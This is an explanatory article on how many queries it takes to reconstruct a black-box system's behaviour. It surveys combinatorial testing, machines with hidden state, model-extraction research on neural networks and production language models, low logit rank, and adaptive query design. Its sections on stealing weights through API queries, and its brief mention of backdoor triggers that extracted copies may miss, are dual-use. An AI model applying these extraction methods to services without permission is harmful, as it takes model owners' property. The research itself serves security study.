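|---|---|---|
| One (the charges simply add up) | 10 | 46 |
| Two | 121 | 856 |
| Three | 1,331 | 8,146 |
| Four | 14,641 | 40,951 |
| Five | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The array sizes in the middle column come from a standard construction, and slightly smaller arrays may exist. The last column counts the independent quantities in the model. A model that includes pairs, for example, has the 46 quantities from before plus 81 for each of the ten pairs of factors.

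This kind of simplicity differs from sparsity, because all five factors affect the price of a parcel. Fewer tests are needed because only a limited number of factors act together.

The interaction rule may not hold for neural networks. Programmers usually write conditions on a few variables, whereas a single unit in a network can combine hundreds of inputs. Instead of individual inputs, testers can choose broader factors, such as the lighting and background of a photograph, and NIST suggests measuring how well a machine-learning data set covers their combinations. But the network may respond to a factor the testers didn't list. For example, testing every combination of shape, size and position would not have revealed that image classifiers rely on texture.

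### Hidden state

The screening system always gives the same form the same verdict. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) calls such a system a trivial machine. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that each input can change, so the same input may produce a different output next time. Apart from any randomness, a language model that stores nothing between conversations is trivial in this sense, because its input includes the whole conversation. An assistant that keeps notes on its user between conversations is non-trivial.

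If the screening system's verdict could depend on the previous form as well as the current one, the investigator would have about a trillion ordered pairs of forms to consider instead of about a million forms. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how to look for such memory in a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. If the wheel's rotation depends on how the crank turned earlier, even after allowing for the crank's current rotation, the box probably contains something like a flywheel. If not, it probably has no important component with memory, though this conclusion covers only the kinds of history the investigator has tried.

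In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied what an investigator can learn about a machine with a finite number of internal states by sending inputs and watching outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine the investigator knows nothing about. For any record of inputs and outputs, some larger machine would have produced the same record but would behave differently afterwards, for example by counting its inputs and changing its behaviour after a million. A finite experiment is enough if the investigator knows the maximum number of states and the machine can reach any state from any other.

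Moore used a machine that works like a combination lock to show how long such an experiment can take. For example, suppose a box with two buttons reports "closed" after every press unless the last 20 presses match its combination. The box needs only 21 internal states, one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 20. But there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and each "closed" rules out at most one of them. Even if the investigator overlaps the attempts as much as possible, finding the combination may take 1,048,595 presses. As with a very strict screening rule, a behavioural model that always gives the common answer, here "closed", would have high fidelity but be of no use.

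Von Foerster concluded that all the time in the universe would not be enough to analyse even relatively simple machines with memory. His example is a machine that reads one of four letters and returns one of four letters. Without memory, there are 4^4 = 256 such machines, and an investigator can identify any of them by trying each letter once. With memory, the machine's internal state determines which of these 256 input-output tables it uses, so it can have up to 256 useful states. Choosing an answer for each letter in each state gives 4^(4 × 256) = 2^2048 possible machines, which von Foerster rounds to 10^620.

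But 2^2048 is the number of possible machines, not the number of tests needed to identify one. Each query has four possible answers, so an answer gives at most 2 bits, and the counting floor is only 2,048 / 2 = 1,024 answers. Including the rules for moving between states, which this count omits, raises the floor to a few thousand. Von Foerster's conclusion still holds for some of these machines, because a machine with 256 states can be a lock with a 256-letter combination, and there are about 10^154 such combinations.

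Smaller machines are much easier to identify than von Foerster suggests. He recalls that his colleague Ross Ashby gave graduate students a box with four possible inputs, four possible outputs and four internal states, and that they still hadn't worked it out by six the next morning. Von Foerster's own formulas give 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, possibilities for such a box, not the 10^126 that Ashby told the students. Moore's results imply that any two such boxes that behave differently can be told apart by some sequence of at most seven inputs. The students could therefore have identified the box by trying all 16,384 seven-input sequences, resetting it before each one. That is too much to do by hand in a night, but a computer connected to the box could do it easily.

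### Which property causes which cost

Sub-symbolic storage does not by itself increase the number of queries needed. The combination lock's explicit rule fits in one sentence, yet identifying a conjunction with conditions on all 20 features can require testing a million forms. A network that computes a single cut-off on a scale of 1,000 steps takes about ten queries, if the investigator knows that it computes nothing else. A large set of explicit rules can also be as tangled as any network. If 30 rules can override one another, the verdict may depend on which of about a billion subsets of them applies.

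*Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* shows that von Foerster's non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine. Enigma's rotors moved with each key press, so pressing the same key again usually produced a different letter. This made the machine very hard to reconstruct from its output, even though nothing about it was sub-symbolic. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the rotors' wiring in 1932, with the help of keys and manuals that a German informant had sold to French intelligence. He already knew the general design, so he had to search a far smaller class than all possible machines with memory.

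Sub-symbolic storage does make it harder to choose a hypothesis class. Suppose a system accepts a form when the number of yeses among certain features is even. An investigator who suspects a rule of this type needs only 21 queries, one with every feature set to no and one more for each of the 20 features. The table for the parcel program would suggest far more, because each of the features in the rule interacts with all the others. To an investigator who doesn't suspect such a rule, the verdicts may look random. The designer of a symbolic system can tell the investigator what type of rule it uses, whereas the developers of a network may not know.

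A monolithic system can take more tests because its inputs may have to be tested jointly, and modules avoid those extra tests only if the investigator knows where one module ends and the next begins. *Gears vs Behavior* adds, in a comment from its author, that anyone who divides a gearbox into two smaller ones must first check for hidden crosstalk between them. This check may take few tests. After 46 quotes, the investigator of the parcel program can predict 300 randomly chosen prices by assuming that the charges are additive. If all 300 predictions are right, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of combinations are exceptions. This takes 346 quotes instead of 100,000, but it may miss some rare exceptions. The same approach works on a monolithic network if its function is separable, because the predictions can succeed without physical modules.

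High capacity raises the number of observations needed to rule out wrong models, but the increase is easy to overestimate for a trained network. Knowing that the screening system is a network with 1,000 weights of 64 bits each lowers the minimum number of queries, calculated by counting the possible models, from over a million to at most 64,000. Training narrows the range further because it is more likely to produce some functions than others. Image classifiers do far better than chance on photographs they have never seen, whereas a network that had learned an arbitrary table would not. Researchers have also found a low-rank structure in language models, so a small part of a table of their outputs can determine much of the rest.

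These regularities reduce the number of queries needed only if the investigator can describe them well enough to exclude the other functions, and "whatever training tends to produce" is not yet a precise hypothesis class. Trained networks can also contain locks. For example, someone who controls the training data can install a backdoor, which makes an otherwise normal network respond unusually to a rare trigger.

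If a system has state, the investigator has to test sequences of inputs instead of single inputs. State is the only one of the four properties that can make the required number of tests unlimited. Resetting the system helps a great deal, because the investigator can then treat each sequence from the starting state as one long input. Resetting is usually possible with a private copy of a program, but it may be impossible with an online service that keeps information about its users.

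### When the system changes

A behavioural model can also stop being correct because someone changes the system. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of a switch on top of the gearbox that disconnects the gears but has never been used. No amount of data on the crank and the wheel would let someone predict what the switch does, but a person who could see the gears would know.

The essay's real-world example is the Phillips curve, a relationship between unemployment and inflation that held in almost a century of data. It broke down in the 1970s after central banks pursued higher inflation and people came to expect it. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown from models of how individuals form expectations and make decisions.

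A known change requires fewer new tests when a system has separate parts. If the delivery company replaces only its weight module, and the total is still the sum of the separate charges, the investigator needs ten new quotes, one for each weight setting. When developers retrain a network, they adjust parameters that many behaviours share, so a change meant to affect one kind of answer may affect others. The investigator then cannot be certain that any particular answer has stayed the same.

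Even so, the investigator doesn't always have to start again after an update. If the old behavioural model of the screening system was exact, the investigator can compare its predictions with the updated system's verdicts on 300 random forms. If all 300 agree, the rule of three again gives 95% confidence that the old model's fidelity to the updated system is at least about 99%. This check uses far fewer forms than the general bound for learning a conjunction from the beginning, but it would probably miss a change that affects only one form in 10,000.

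## How many queries has it taken to reconstruct real neural networks?

Computer security researchers have measured how many queries it takes to copy real networks, because a company that sells a model's answers wants to know whether a customer could use them to reproduce the model. They used fewer than 70 queries to make rough copies of small classifiers, and about 3 million to make an almost exact copy of a network with 100,000 weights. They used tens of millions to recover a single layer from commercial language models.

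### Approximate copies

A program that learns a decision tree divides its training cases between two branches at each split, so after a few splits only a handful may remain to decide the next one. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN solves this by generating new inputs that reach the branch and having the network classify them. On four test problems, including the diagnosis of heart disease, TREPAN's trees gave the same classification as the networks on about 86% to 96% of unseen cases.

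*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a similar method. The program first estimates how the training cases are distributed, so that the inputs it generates are plausible. It starts with a tree that gives every input the same answer. To split a branch, it draws n new inputs that reach that branch, collects the black box's answers, and picks the feature and threshold that best separate them.

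They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tree misses positive answers or wrongly adds them. On three small medical data sets, their trees scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842 at copying neural networks. CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm that generates no new inputs, scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820. The extra queries slightly improved fidelity on all three data sets.

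Each step in building the tree takes n answers from the model. For a model that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, Bastani and colleagues set n to 1,000. Trees of the size they tested have 31 nodes, 15 of them splits, so each tree took at least 15,000 answers, although the model itself had learned from only 404 patients. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, which has four input features, they set n to 200.

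Far fewer queries can be enough when the problem is easy. Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu, in *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency*, assumed that the owner of a black box would charge for queries or become suspicious of a customer who sent too many. They trained classifiers on 686 banknotes, some of them forged, and limited themselves to at most 68 queries, about a tenth of the number of notes. The trees they built to copy the classifiers agreed with them on more than 90% of unseen notes, though they could still disagree on up to one in ten. These trees had only about five leaves, so there was little to learn.

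### Nearly exact copies

Most attempts to copy a network exactly have been on networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and returns the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If an investigator moves the input steadily in one direction, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes. The size of that change depends on the unit's weights. By measuring enough of these changes, an investigator can work out the first layer, then calculate its outputs and study the next layer in the same way. The number of queries therefore depends on how many units and weights the network has, rather than on how many combinations of inputs are possible.

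The question goes back to Baum (1991). Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions and decision trees that Amazon and BigML offered online in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Jagielski and colleagues copied a network with one hidden layer in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020). Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that copying a network resembles breaking a cipher, and extended the method to deeper networks, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Carlini, Paleka and colleagues studied commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Ito, Miura and Todo studied deep networks that return only a label in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025).

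| Work | What the researchers tried to copy | Content of each answer | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues (2016) | Logistic regressions and decision trees on commercial services | Label with probability or confidence | 650 to 4,013 | Near-perfect fidelity |
| Jagielski and colleagues (2020) | Network with one hidden layer and 100,000 weights | Full numerical output | About 1.2 million | Same label on almost every test image |
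| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Network with one hidden layer and 100,000 weights | Full numerical output | About 3 million | Largest error about 0.00000003 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Network with two hidden layers and 4,000 weights | Full numerical output | About 370,000 | Largest error below one in a trillion |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Last layer of OpenAI's ada model | Log-probabilities of five tokens | Under 20 million | Layer recovered, apart from an unknown linear transformation |
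| Ito and colleagues (2025) | Networks of 20 layers with 256 units each | Label only | Grows exponentially with depth for the existing method | Exact recovery can be impossible |

The 2020 copy of the larger network took about 30 queries per weight. For a network of that size at 1% error, the general bound for random yes/no observations gives about 444 million observations, roughly 150 times as many. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the inputs, because the bound is a worst case and each query in 2020 returned a precise number instead of a yes or no.

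These results required that the investigator could submit any list of numbers as an input, received very precise outputs, and knew how many layers the network had and how many units were in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the last of these conditions. Its method guesses the width of a layer, starting from one unit, and tries to recover the weights. Wrong guesses can be detected. For instance, if the guess is three units too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Shen and colleagues report complete reconstructions of a range of ReLU networks, and believe that these are the first for deep networks of unknown architecture. They still needed the raw numerical output.

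None of this carries over directly to a large language model, for reasons that Carlini and colleagues list. A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an investigator can't change it by a tiny amount. The model also contains components other than ReLU units, its outputs have limited precision, and it is many thousands of times larger than the networks in the 2020 experiments.

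### Why richer answers reduce the count

Suppose a lender's system multiplies each of 20 numerical inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and accepts an application if the total is positive. If the system reports the total, 21 queries are enough to reconstruct it, one for the constant and one for each weight. The same number is enough if it reports a probability calculated from the total by the usual logistic formula, because the investigator can reverse the formula. If it reports only accept or reject, the investigator has to search for the point at which the verdict changes. Locating that point to one part in a million takes about 20 queries, each halving the remaining range, and the investigator needs a point for each of the 20 inputs, so the total is about 400 queries. The overall scale of the weights still remains unknown, because doubling all of them and the constant would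 not change any verdict.

The production language model study measured the same effect on a larger scale. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It calculates the logits by multiplying a shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix, its last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, 4,096 internal numbers produce 32,000 logits.

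The 32,000 logits therefore can't vary independently. Once an investigator has seen 4,096 sufficiently different lists of logits, every further list is a weighted sum of those. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2,048 internal values. Each of the first 2,048 lists added something new, and later ones added only rounding error. They used this method to estimate the number of internal values in six open models, and five of the estimates were within one of the true number. For the sixth model, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively used only 757.

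They knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of logits, so they had to reconstruct each list from what the services did return, using a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The table shows how many queries this takes for different kinds of answer. The last column applies those figures to a layer the size of LLaMA 7B's, which has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, entries.

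| Content of each answer | Queries per logit | Precision in bits | Queries for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 | 33 million |
| Log-probability of the top token | 1.0 | 6.1 | 131 million |
| Top token only, most efficient method | 3.7 | 18.0 | 485 million |
| Top token only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 billion |

Dividing the precision by the number of queries gives the information in each answer. An answer with five log-probabilities yielded 92 bits, whereas an answer that only named a token yielded fewer than five, even with the most efficient method. This agrees with the counting floor, which falls as the number of possible answers rises. But extra numbers help only if they are reliable. Carlini and colleagues also tried a method that in theory extracts more from the same five log-probabilities, but rounding errors made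 it less precise and increased the number of queries to 0.64 per logit.

With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For a version of GPT-3.5, they stopped after finding the number of internal values, which took under 40 million queries and cost $200. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would take up to ten times as many queries. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they had found. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive.

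The last layer is a small part of a language model (under 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B), and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers.

### Which networks can be learned efficiently?

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. If they grow exponentially, for example by doubling with every unit or layer added, the method soon becomes impractical.

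Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* that an efficient method can learn ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of units, the size of the weights and the inverse of the acceptable error. The investigator must choose the inputs and receive numerical outputs. Nobody has found an equally general, efficient method that works from random examples, and earlier hardness results suggest that there may not be one.

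Their proof had to deal with a difficulty that earlier experiments on trained networks had largely avoided. Three ReLU units can combine to produce an output that is zero everywhere except for a small bump. All three units are off to the left of the bump, and all three are on to its right, where their contributions cancel. If an investigator tests the two ends and the middle of a long range, the output will usually be zero at all three points, which gives no hint about which half contains the bump. The investigator therefore has to test points at intervals no wider than the bump, so finding a bump that occupies a thousandth of the range can take about 1,000 queries. Repeated halving would take about ten queries if each answer showed which half to search.

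Chen and colleagues also showed that exact weights cannot be recovered in general, because no fixed number of queries can always distinguish units with nearly identical weights. Their method replaces each cluster of similar units with a few representatives. The resulting network gives nearly the same outputs as the original on typical inputs, although its units may not match the original's.

There is probably no efficient method for learning some deeper networks. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks above a certain fixed depth, even if the investigator can choose every input and see the exact numerical output. The proof assumes that either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true. If so, there are functions that are easy to calculate with a secret key but look like random tables to anyone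 without it. A fairly small network can calculate such a function, so an efficient method for learning all networks of that depth would let someone without the key tell the function from a random table.

The obstacle is computing time, not data. Suppose the secret key has 128 bits and each answer is yes or no. A wrong key predicts each answer correctly about half the time, so after 200 answers the right key is almost certainly the only one that still fits. But the investigator may have no better way to find it than trying about 2^128 keys.

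The hardness theorem does not contradict the successful reconstructions of 2020 and 2026. It says that no efficient method works on every network of a certain depth, and a network trained to recognise handwritten digits is unlikely to hide a cipher. Between one hidden layer and the depth that the theorem requires, it is unknown whether chosen queries are enough. (The two hidden layers in the title refer to learning from random examples, which is harder.)

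### Units that never switch

When a system returns only labels, an investigator can still trace the boundary between them. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off. At the 2025 Eurocrypt conference, Carlini and others presented a method that recovers the weights from these bends. They claimed that the number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of units and layers.

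Ito and colleagues pointed out that this claim assumes the investigator will see every unit switch. They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fed them random inputs and recorded how often each unit was on. In every layer, they looked for the units that were most nearly always on or always off. The chance that an input would put such a unit in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each unit was proportional to how often it switched. An investigator with a million queries is therefore unlikely to learn anything about a unit that switches once in a billion inputs.

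The investigator can leave out a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but a unit that is always on affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues left out one always-on unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, using networks for which they had collected 10 million bends. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off above zero. A unit that is on for every possible input only adds up its inputs, so other combinations of weights in neighbouring layers would produce exactly the same answers, and no number of queries can determine its weights.

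Ito and colleagues also propose a way round the problem, which is to work out the combined effect of these units from bends caused by the next layer. This doesn't recover the exact weights, but the resulting network gives the same answers as the original as long as the units remain in their usual states. Its answers may differ on the rare input that switches one of the units, and such an input could be the trigger of a backdoor.

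It is unclear how common these units are in practice. Earlier researchers had noticed them but found few or none in the networks they tested. Twenty plain layers in a row is also unusual, since most modern deep networks have shortcuts that carry signals past some layers.

### Low logit rank

Reconstructing every weight of a large language model looks impractical, but the model's behaviour may be simpler than its weights suggest. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for simpler structure in a large table of a model's outputs.

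To build the table, they took one list of text fragments as beginnings, which they call histories, and another as continuations, which they call futures. Each row stands for one history, and each column stands for a future together with one possible next token. To fill in a cell, they gave the model the history followed by the future and recorded the logit of that token, relative to the average for all tokens. A row therefore describes how the model would respond to many continuations of the same beginning.

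The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be made by scaling and adding. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row. If one history has the entries 2 and 4, and another has 3 in the first of those columns, its entry in the second must be 6, so an investigator doesn't need to query it. In a table of rank 500 with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, 500 suitable rows and 500 suitable columns, which contain 9.75 million of the 100 million cells, determine the rest. At a fixed rank, the fraction of cells needed shrinks as the table grows, because the number needed rises roughly in proportion to the table's width while the total rises with the square of the width.

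The last layer of a language model guarantees a low rank for the next token. Golowich and colleagues tested whether the low rank persists further into the text. They used five open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, two of them versions of OLMo and the others Llama, Gemma and Mamba. The largest tables combined about 10,000 histories with 10,000 futures, or about 100 million texts, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future.

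A table of low rank approximated each of the tables well, though none had an exactly low rank. Golowich and colleagues calculated each table's singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes to the table. The contribution of the i-th dimension fell roughly in proportion to 1/i^α, where α was slightly above one half for most of the models and 0.536 for the larger OLMo. When α is above one half, the rank needed for a given relative accuracy stays the same however large the table becomes, but when α is below one half, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table.

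The low rank comes from training. An untrained version of OLMo had an α of 0.374, and the low-rank pattern appeared early in training. When Golowich and colleagues replaced the futures with nonsensical shuffled tokens, many of the relationships between histories survived, so tests on one set of texts can give information about the model's behaviour on quite different ones. Nobody can fill in the table for all possible texts, so the claim that the pattern holds for the full table is an extrapolation from smaller tables that follow the same curve.

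### What the learning guarantee promises

The same paper proves that an investigator can efficiently learn a model with exactly low logit rank, using a number of queries polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size, text length and inverse of the acceptable error. Real models have only approximately low rank, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the proof to that case. The learned model produces whole texts with nearly the same probabilities as the original.

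The guarantee requires the error of the approximation to fall quickly as the rank d increases, in proportion to 1/d^C for some sufficiently large C. Measured models do not meet this condition. In an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell in proportion to 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes a rank 1,024 times as large. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and regard the result as the first guarantee for a class of models that plausibly resembles modern language models. The result gives reason to expect that efficient learning is possible, but does not yet prove that it works on any existing system.

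The guarantee also requires that the investigator can submit any text and receive the logits of every possible next token, which is more than many commercial services provide. Someone who sees only texts that the model has written may be unable to learn it efficiently, even if its rank is 2, because such a model can encode a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The theorem also gives no query budget for a particular model, because a polynomial bound can be enormous.

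In a small demonstration, Golowich and colleagues used a simplified version of their algorithm to produce a rank-4,000 copy of an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the copy continued with "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". Its sentences are readable but sometimes nonsensical.

### Accurate copies and understandable models

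A nearly exact copy is useful because its owner can run it without limit and inspect every weight, but it is as hard to understand as the original. The recovered layers of ada and babbage are even less informative, because Carlini and colleagues know them only up to an unknown linear transformation. The individual numbers therefore need not correspond to anything the model calculates.

A language model with low logit rank can be written in a simpler form, but that form is still not readable. Golowich and colleagues show that a language model of logit rank d is equivalent to a system that stores d numbers and, each time it reads a token, multiplies them by that token's matrix. If d is 4,000, each matrix contains 16 million numbers.

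People can read a decision tree of 31 nodes. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students who had studied machine learning to answer questions about such trees and about other readable models, such as lists of rules. One question was how a patient would have to change to receive a different prediction. The students did at least as well with the trees as with the other models. The trees also exposed a problem with cause and effect in the diabetes model, which a physician confirmed.

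But more than one tree may predict a system's answers well. Bastani and colleagues ran their program ten times on the diabetes model and compared the resulting trees node by node. With 2,000 samples for each step, two trees had the same feature and threshold at 52% of corresponding nodes on average. With 20,000 samples, the figure rose to only 67%.

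## Why can choosing each test after seeing the last answer save tests?

Sequential testing can save queries by letting the tester choose the inputs and use earlier answers to guide those choices. When the tester is looking for a cut-off, nearly all the saving comes from using earlier answers. When the tester is identifying a conjunction, starting from a form that the system has accepted, the saving comes from choosing the inputs. Neither helps much with a parity rule.

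### A cut-off, a conjunction and a parity rule

Suppose a system gives every applicant a whole-number score from 1 to 1,023 and accepts those at or above a hidden cut-off. The cut-off may be any of these scores, or 1,024 if the system accepts nobody, so there are 1,024 possibilities. Binary search checks the middle of the remaining range each time and always finds the cut-off in ten tests.

A fixed design needs 1,023 queries. Cut-offs of 300 and 301 give different verdicts only on a score of 300, so a design that omits that score can't distinguish them. The same applies to every pair of neighbouring cut-offs, so the design must include every score. If the scores are drawn at random, the investigator is certain of the cut-off once the scores on either side of it have both come up, which takes about 1,535 draws on average. Choosing the inputs in advance therefore takes a third fewer queries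 than drawing them at random, and choosing each one after seeing the last answer reduces the number by a further factor of about 100.

Bisection also saves tests when the investigator accepts some error. On a continuous scale with evenly spread inputs, locating the cut-off to within 1% takes 49 evenly spaced tests, or six by bisection. Locating it to within 0.1% takes 499 evenly spaced tests, or nine by bisection. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), if ε is the accepted error, the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of bisection steps grows only with log(1/ε). Computer scientists call this an exponential saving.

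For the conjunction, suppose the investigator of the screening system has one accepted form, which must meet every condition. They make 20 copies and change a different feature in each. If the system rejects a copy, the changed feature is one of the conditions, and the original form has the required value. If the system accepts the copy, it ignores that feature. The 20 verdicts identify the rule exactly. With random forms, this took about 80 queries for a rule with three conditions and far more for a stricter one.

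The investigator can send all 20 copies together, because the choice of each copy doesn't depend on the verdict on another. Sequential testing can't improve on this in the worst case, because any of the 2^20 subsets of features could be the set of conditions, and telling them apart takes at least 20 yes/no verdicts. The method needs an accepted form to start from, and finding one can take much longer than the rest.

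Choosing each test after seeing the last answer becomes useful again if the investigator knows that few features matter. Suppose three of 1,000 features matter. The investigator can change many features of the accepted form at once. If the system still accepts it, none of those features matters. If not, the investigator can halve the group repeatedly until they find one that does. Finding all three this way takes at most 34 queries, including a final check that no others matter. Changing one feature at a time would take 1,000 queries, but testing about 230 overlapping groups, all chosen beforehand, is enough to identify any three. Compared with this better fixed design, choosing tests in sequence reduces the number of queries from about 230 to at most 34.

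A parity rule accepts a form if an unknown subset of the features contains an odd number of 1s. As with the earlier even-number rule, forms with a single 1 reveal the subset, so 20 queries are enough if the investigator knows that the rule accepts odd numbers. There are 2^20 possible subsets, so no sequential method can guarantee success with fewer than 20 queries. Random forms do almost as well, because each verdict gives an equation about the subset, and about 22 random equations are enough on average to determine 20 yes/no unknowns.

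| What the investigator wants to find | Random inputs | Fixed design | Sequential testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 cut-offs | About 1,535 on average | 1,023 | 10 |
| A conjunction on 20 features, given an accepted form | About 80 for three conditions | 20 | 20 |
| A parity rule on 20 features | About 22 on average | 20 | 20 |

### Why the sequence matters for some rules

The best query divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly, so sequential testing helps when earlier answers change which query does that. If the system accepts a score of 512, testing 768 adds no information, because the system would accept 768 under every remaining cut-off. If it had rejected 512, 768 would be the best choice. With a parity rule, however, a form that tests feature 7 halves the remaining possibilities whatever the investigator has learned about the other features, so those earlier answers don't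 help in choosing the test.

The restriction on what the investigator can ask therefore matters as much as the unknown rule. Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020), in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*, make this point about binary search. Someone searching a line can only ask whether the target is to the left or right of a chosen point. If they could ask whether the target belongs to any chosen set, they could number the 1,024 positions in binary and ask about each of the ten digits. They could write all ten questions in advance, and bisection also takes ten.

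Lecomte and colleagues also studied a problem in which queries closer to the target give more precise answers. An infection spreads along a line of n people from an unknown source, and the investigator can ask anyone how long it took to reach them. Each step takes one day on average, with random variation. The error in the estimated distance to the source grows with the square root of that distance. If the variation is about a day per step, an answer from someone a million places from the source narrows the search to about a thousand people. A second query near those people narrows it to about 30, and a third to about six. When each query is chosen using the previous answers, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. In a fixed design it grows in proportion to n, because only a query close to the source can identify it, and the investigator doesn't know beforehand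 where the source is.

A small change to a problem can determine whether sequential testing saves queries. Suppose an investigator wants to sort 1,000 items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) shows that fixed designs are as powerful as sequential ones when there are two groups, but can need far more queries when there are three. With at most two groups, comparing the first item with each of the other 999 is enough to sort them all. With up to three, the items that don't match the first may belong to two different groups. A sequential investigator picks one of those items and compares it with the rest of them, using at most 1,997 queries in total. A fixed design has to compare all 499,500 pairs, because any two items could be the only ones outside the main group.

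For some problems, planning every measurement beforehand never loses much accuracy. When an investigator fits a straight line, the accuracy of the estimated slope depends on where they take the measurements, not on the results. Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, give this as a property of the linear models for which statisticians developed classical experimental design. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) describes a related result for linear problems, in which both the measurements and the quantity of interest are linear functions of the unknown. For any deterministic sequential method, there is a deterministic fixed design with the same number of measurements and at most twice the worst-case error. This design takes the measurements that the sequential method would take if every answer were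 zero. The result doesn't extend to methods that choose measurements at random. According to *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information* (2024), the advantage of sequential methods in error can then grow almost in proportion to the number of measurements.

### How much is a query worth?

When some hypotheses are more likely than others, dividing them into equal numbers is no longer the right aim. Expected information gain allows for this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty that a query is predicted to bring:

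EIG(x) = H(h) − Σ P(y | x) × H(h | x, y)

Here x is the query, h is the unknown hypothesis, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log2 p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. The first term is the current uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty after the answer.

Suppose an investigator has three hypotheses about the screening system. It may require only a licence (probability 50%), only the absence of a fine (25%), or both (25%). The entropy of this distribution is 1.5 bits.

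| Form | Hypotheses that predict acceptance | Chance of acceptance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and a fine | Licence only | 50% | 1 bit |
| No licence and no fine | No fine only | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| Licence and no fine | All three | 100% | 0 bits |

The first form is the best. Acceptance would settle the question, and rejection would leave two equally likely hypotheses, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits.

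If the system gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the gains from the first two forms fall to about 0.53 and 0.41 bits. The gain from a query is now the investigator's uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from noise. If the system's answer to some input is effectively a coin toss, the investigator can't predict it but learns nothing from seeing it.

Choosing the query with the highest expected information gain at each step means planning only one step ahead, so an investigator may miss a query that is useful mainly because of what it makes possible next. This method also treats all uncertainty as equally important. Reyes and Powell describe a search for a cancer drug among 100,000 possible molecules, with money to test 40 or 50. The researchers need to know only which molecule works best, not how well each one works. Reyes and Powell recommend the knowledge gradient,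 a rule that selects the experiment expected to improve the final choice most. An investigator who wants a behavioural model of the whole system has more reason to reduce uncertainty everywhere.

Calculating the gain exactly requires a list of hypotheses and their probabilities, which is impossible to make if the candidates are neural networks. A common substitute is a committee of models. The investigator fits several models to the answers collected so far, for example from different random starting points, and looks for the input on which their predictions split most evenly. With ten models, a five-to-five split has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one split. The investigator submits the chosen input, adds the answer to the data, and refits the committee.

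This approximates expected information gain if the system's answers are reliable and the committee is a fair sample of the hypotheses that remain. In 1988, Angluin raised the difficulty of sampling fairly when discussing a similar method based on majority votes. If all the models in the committee share a mistaken assumption, they will agree on inputs where they are all wrong, and the investigator will see no reason to test those inputs.

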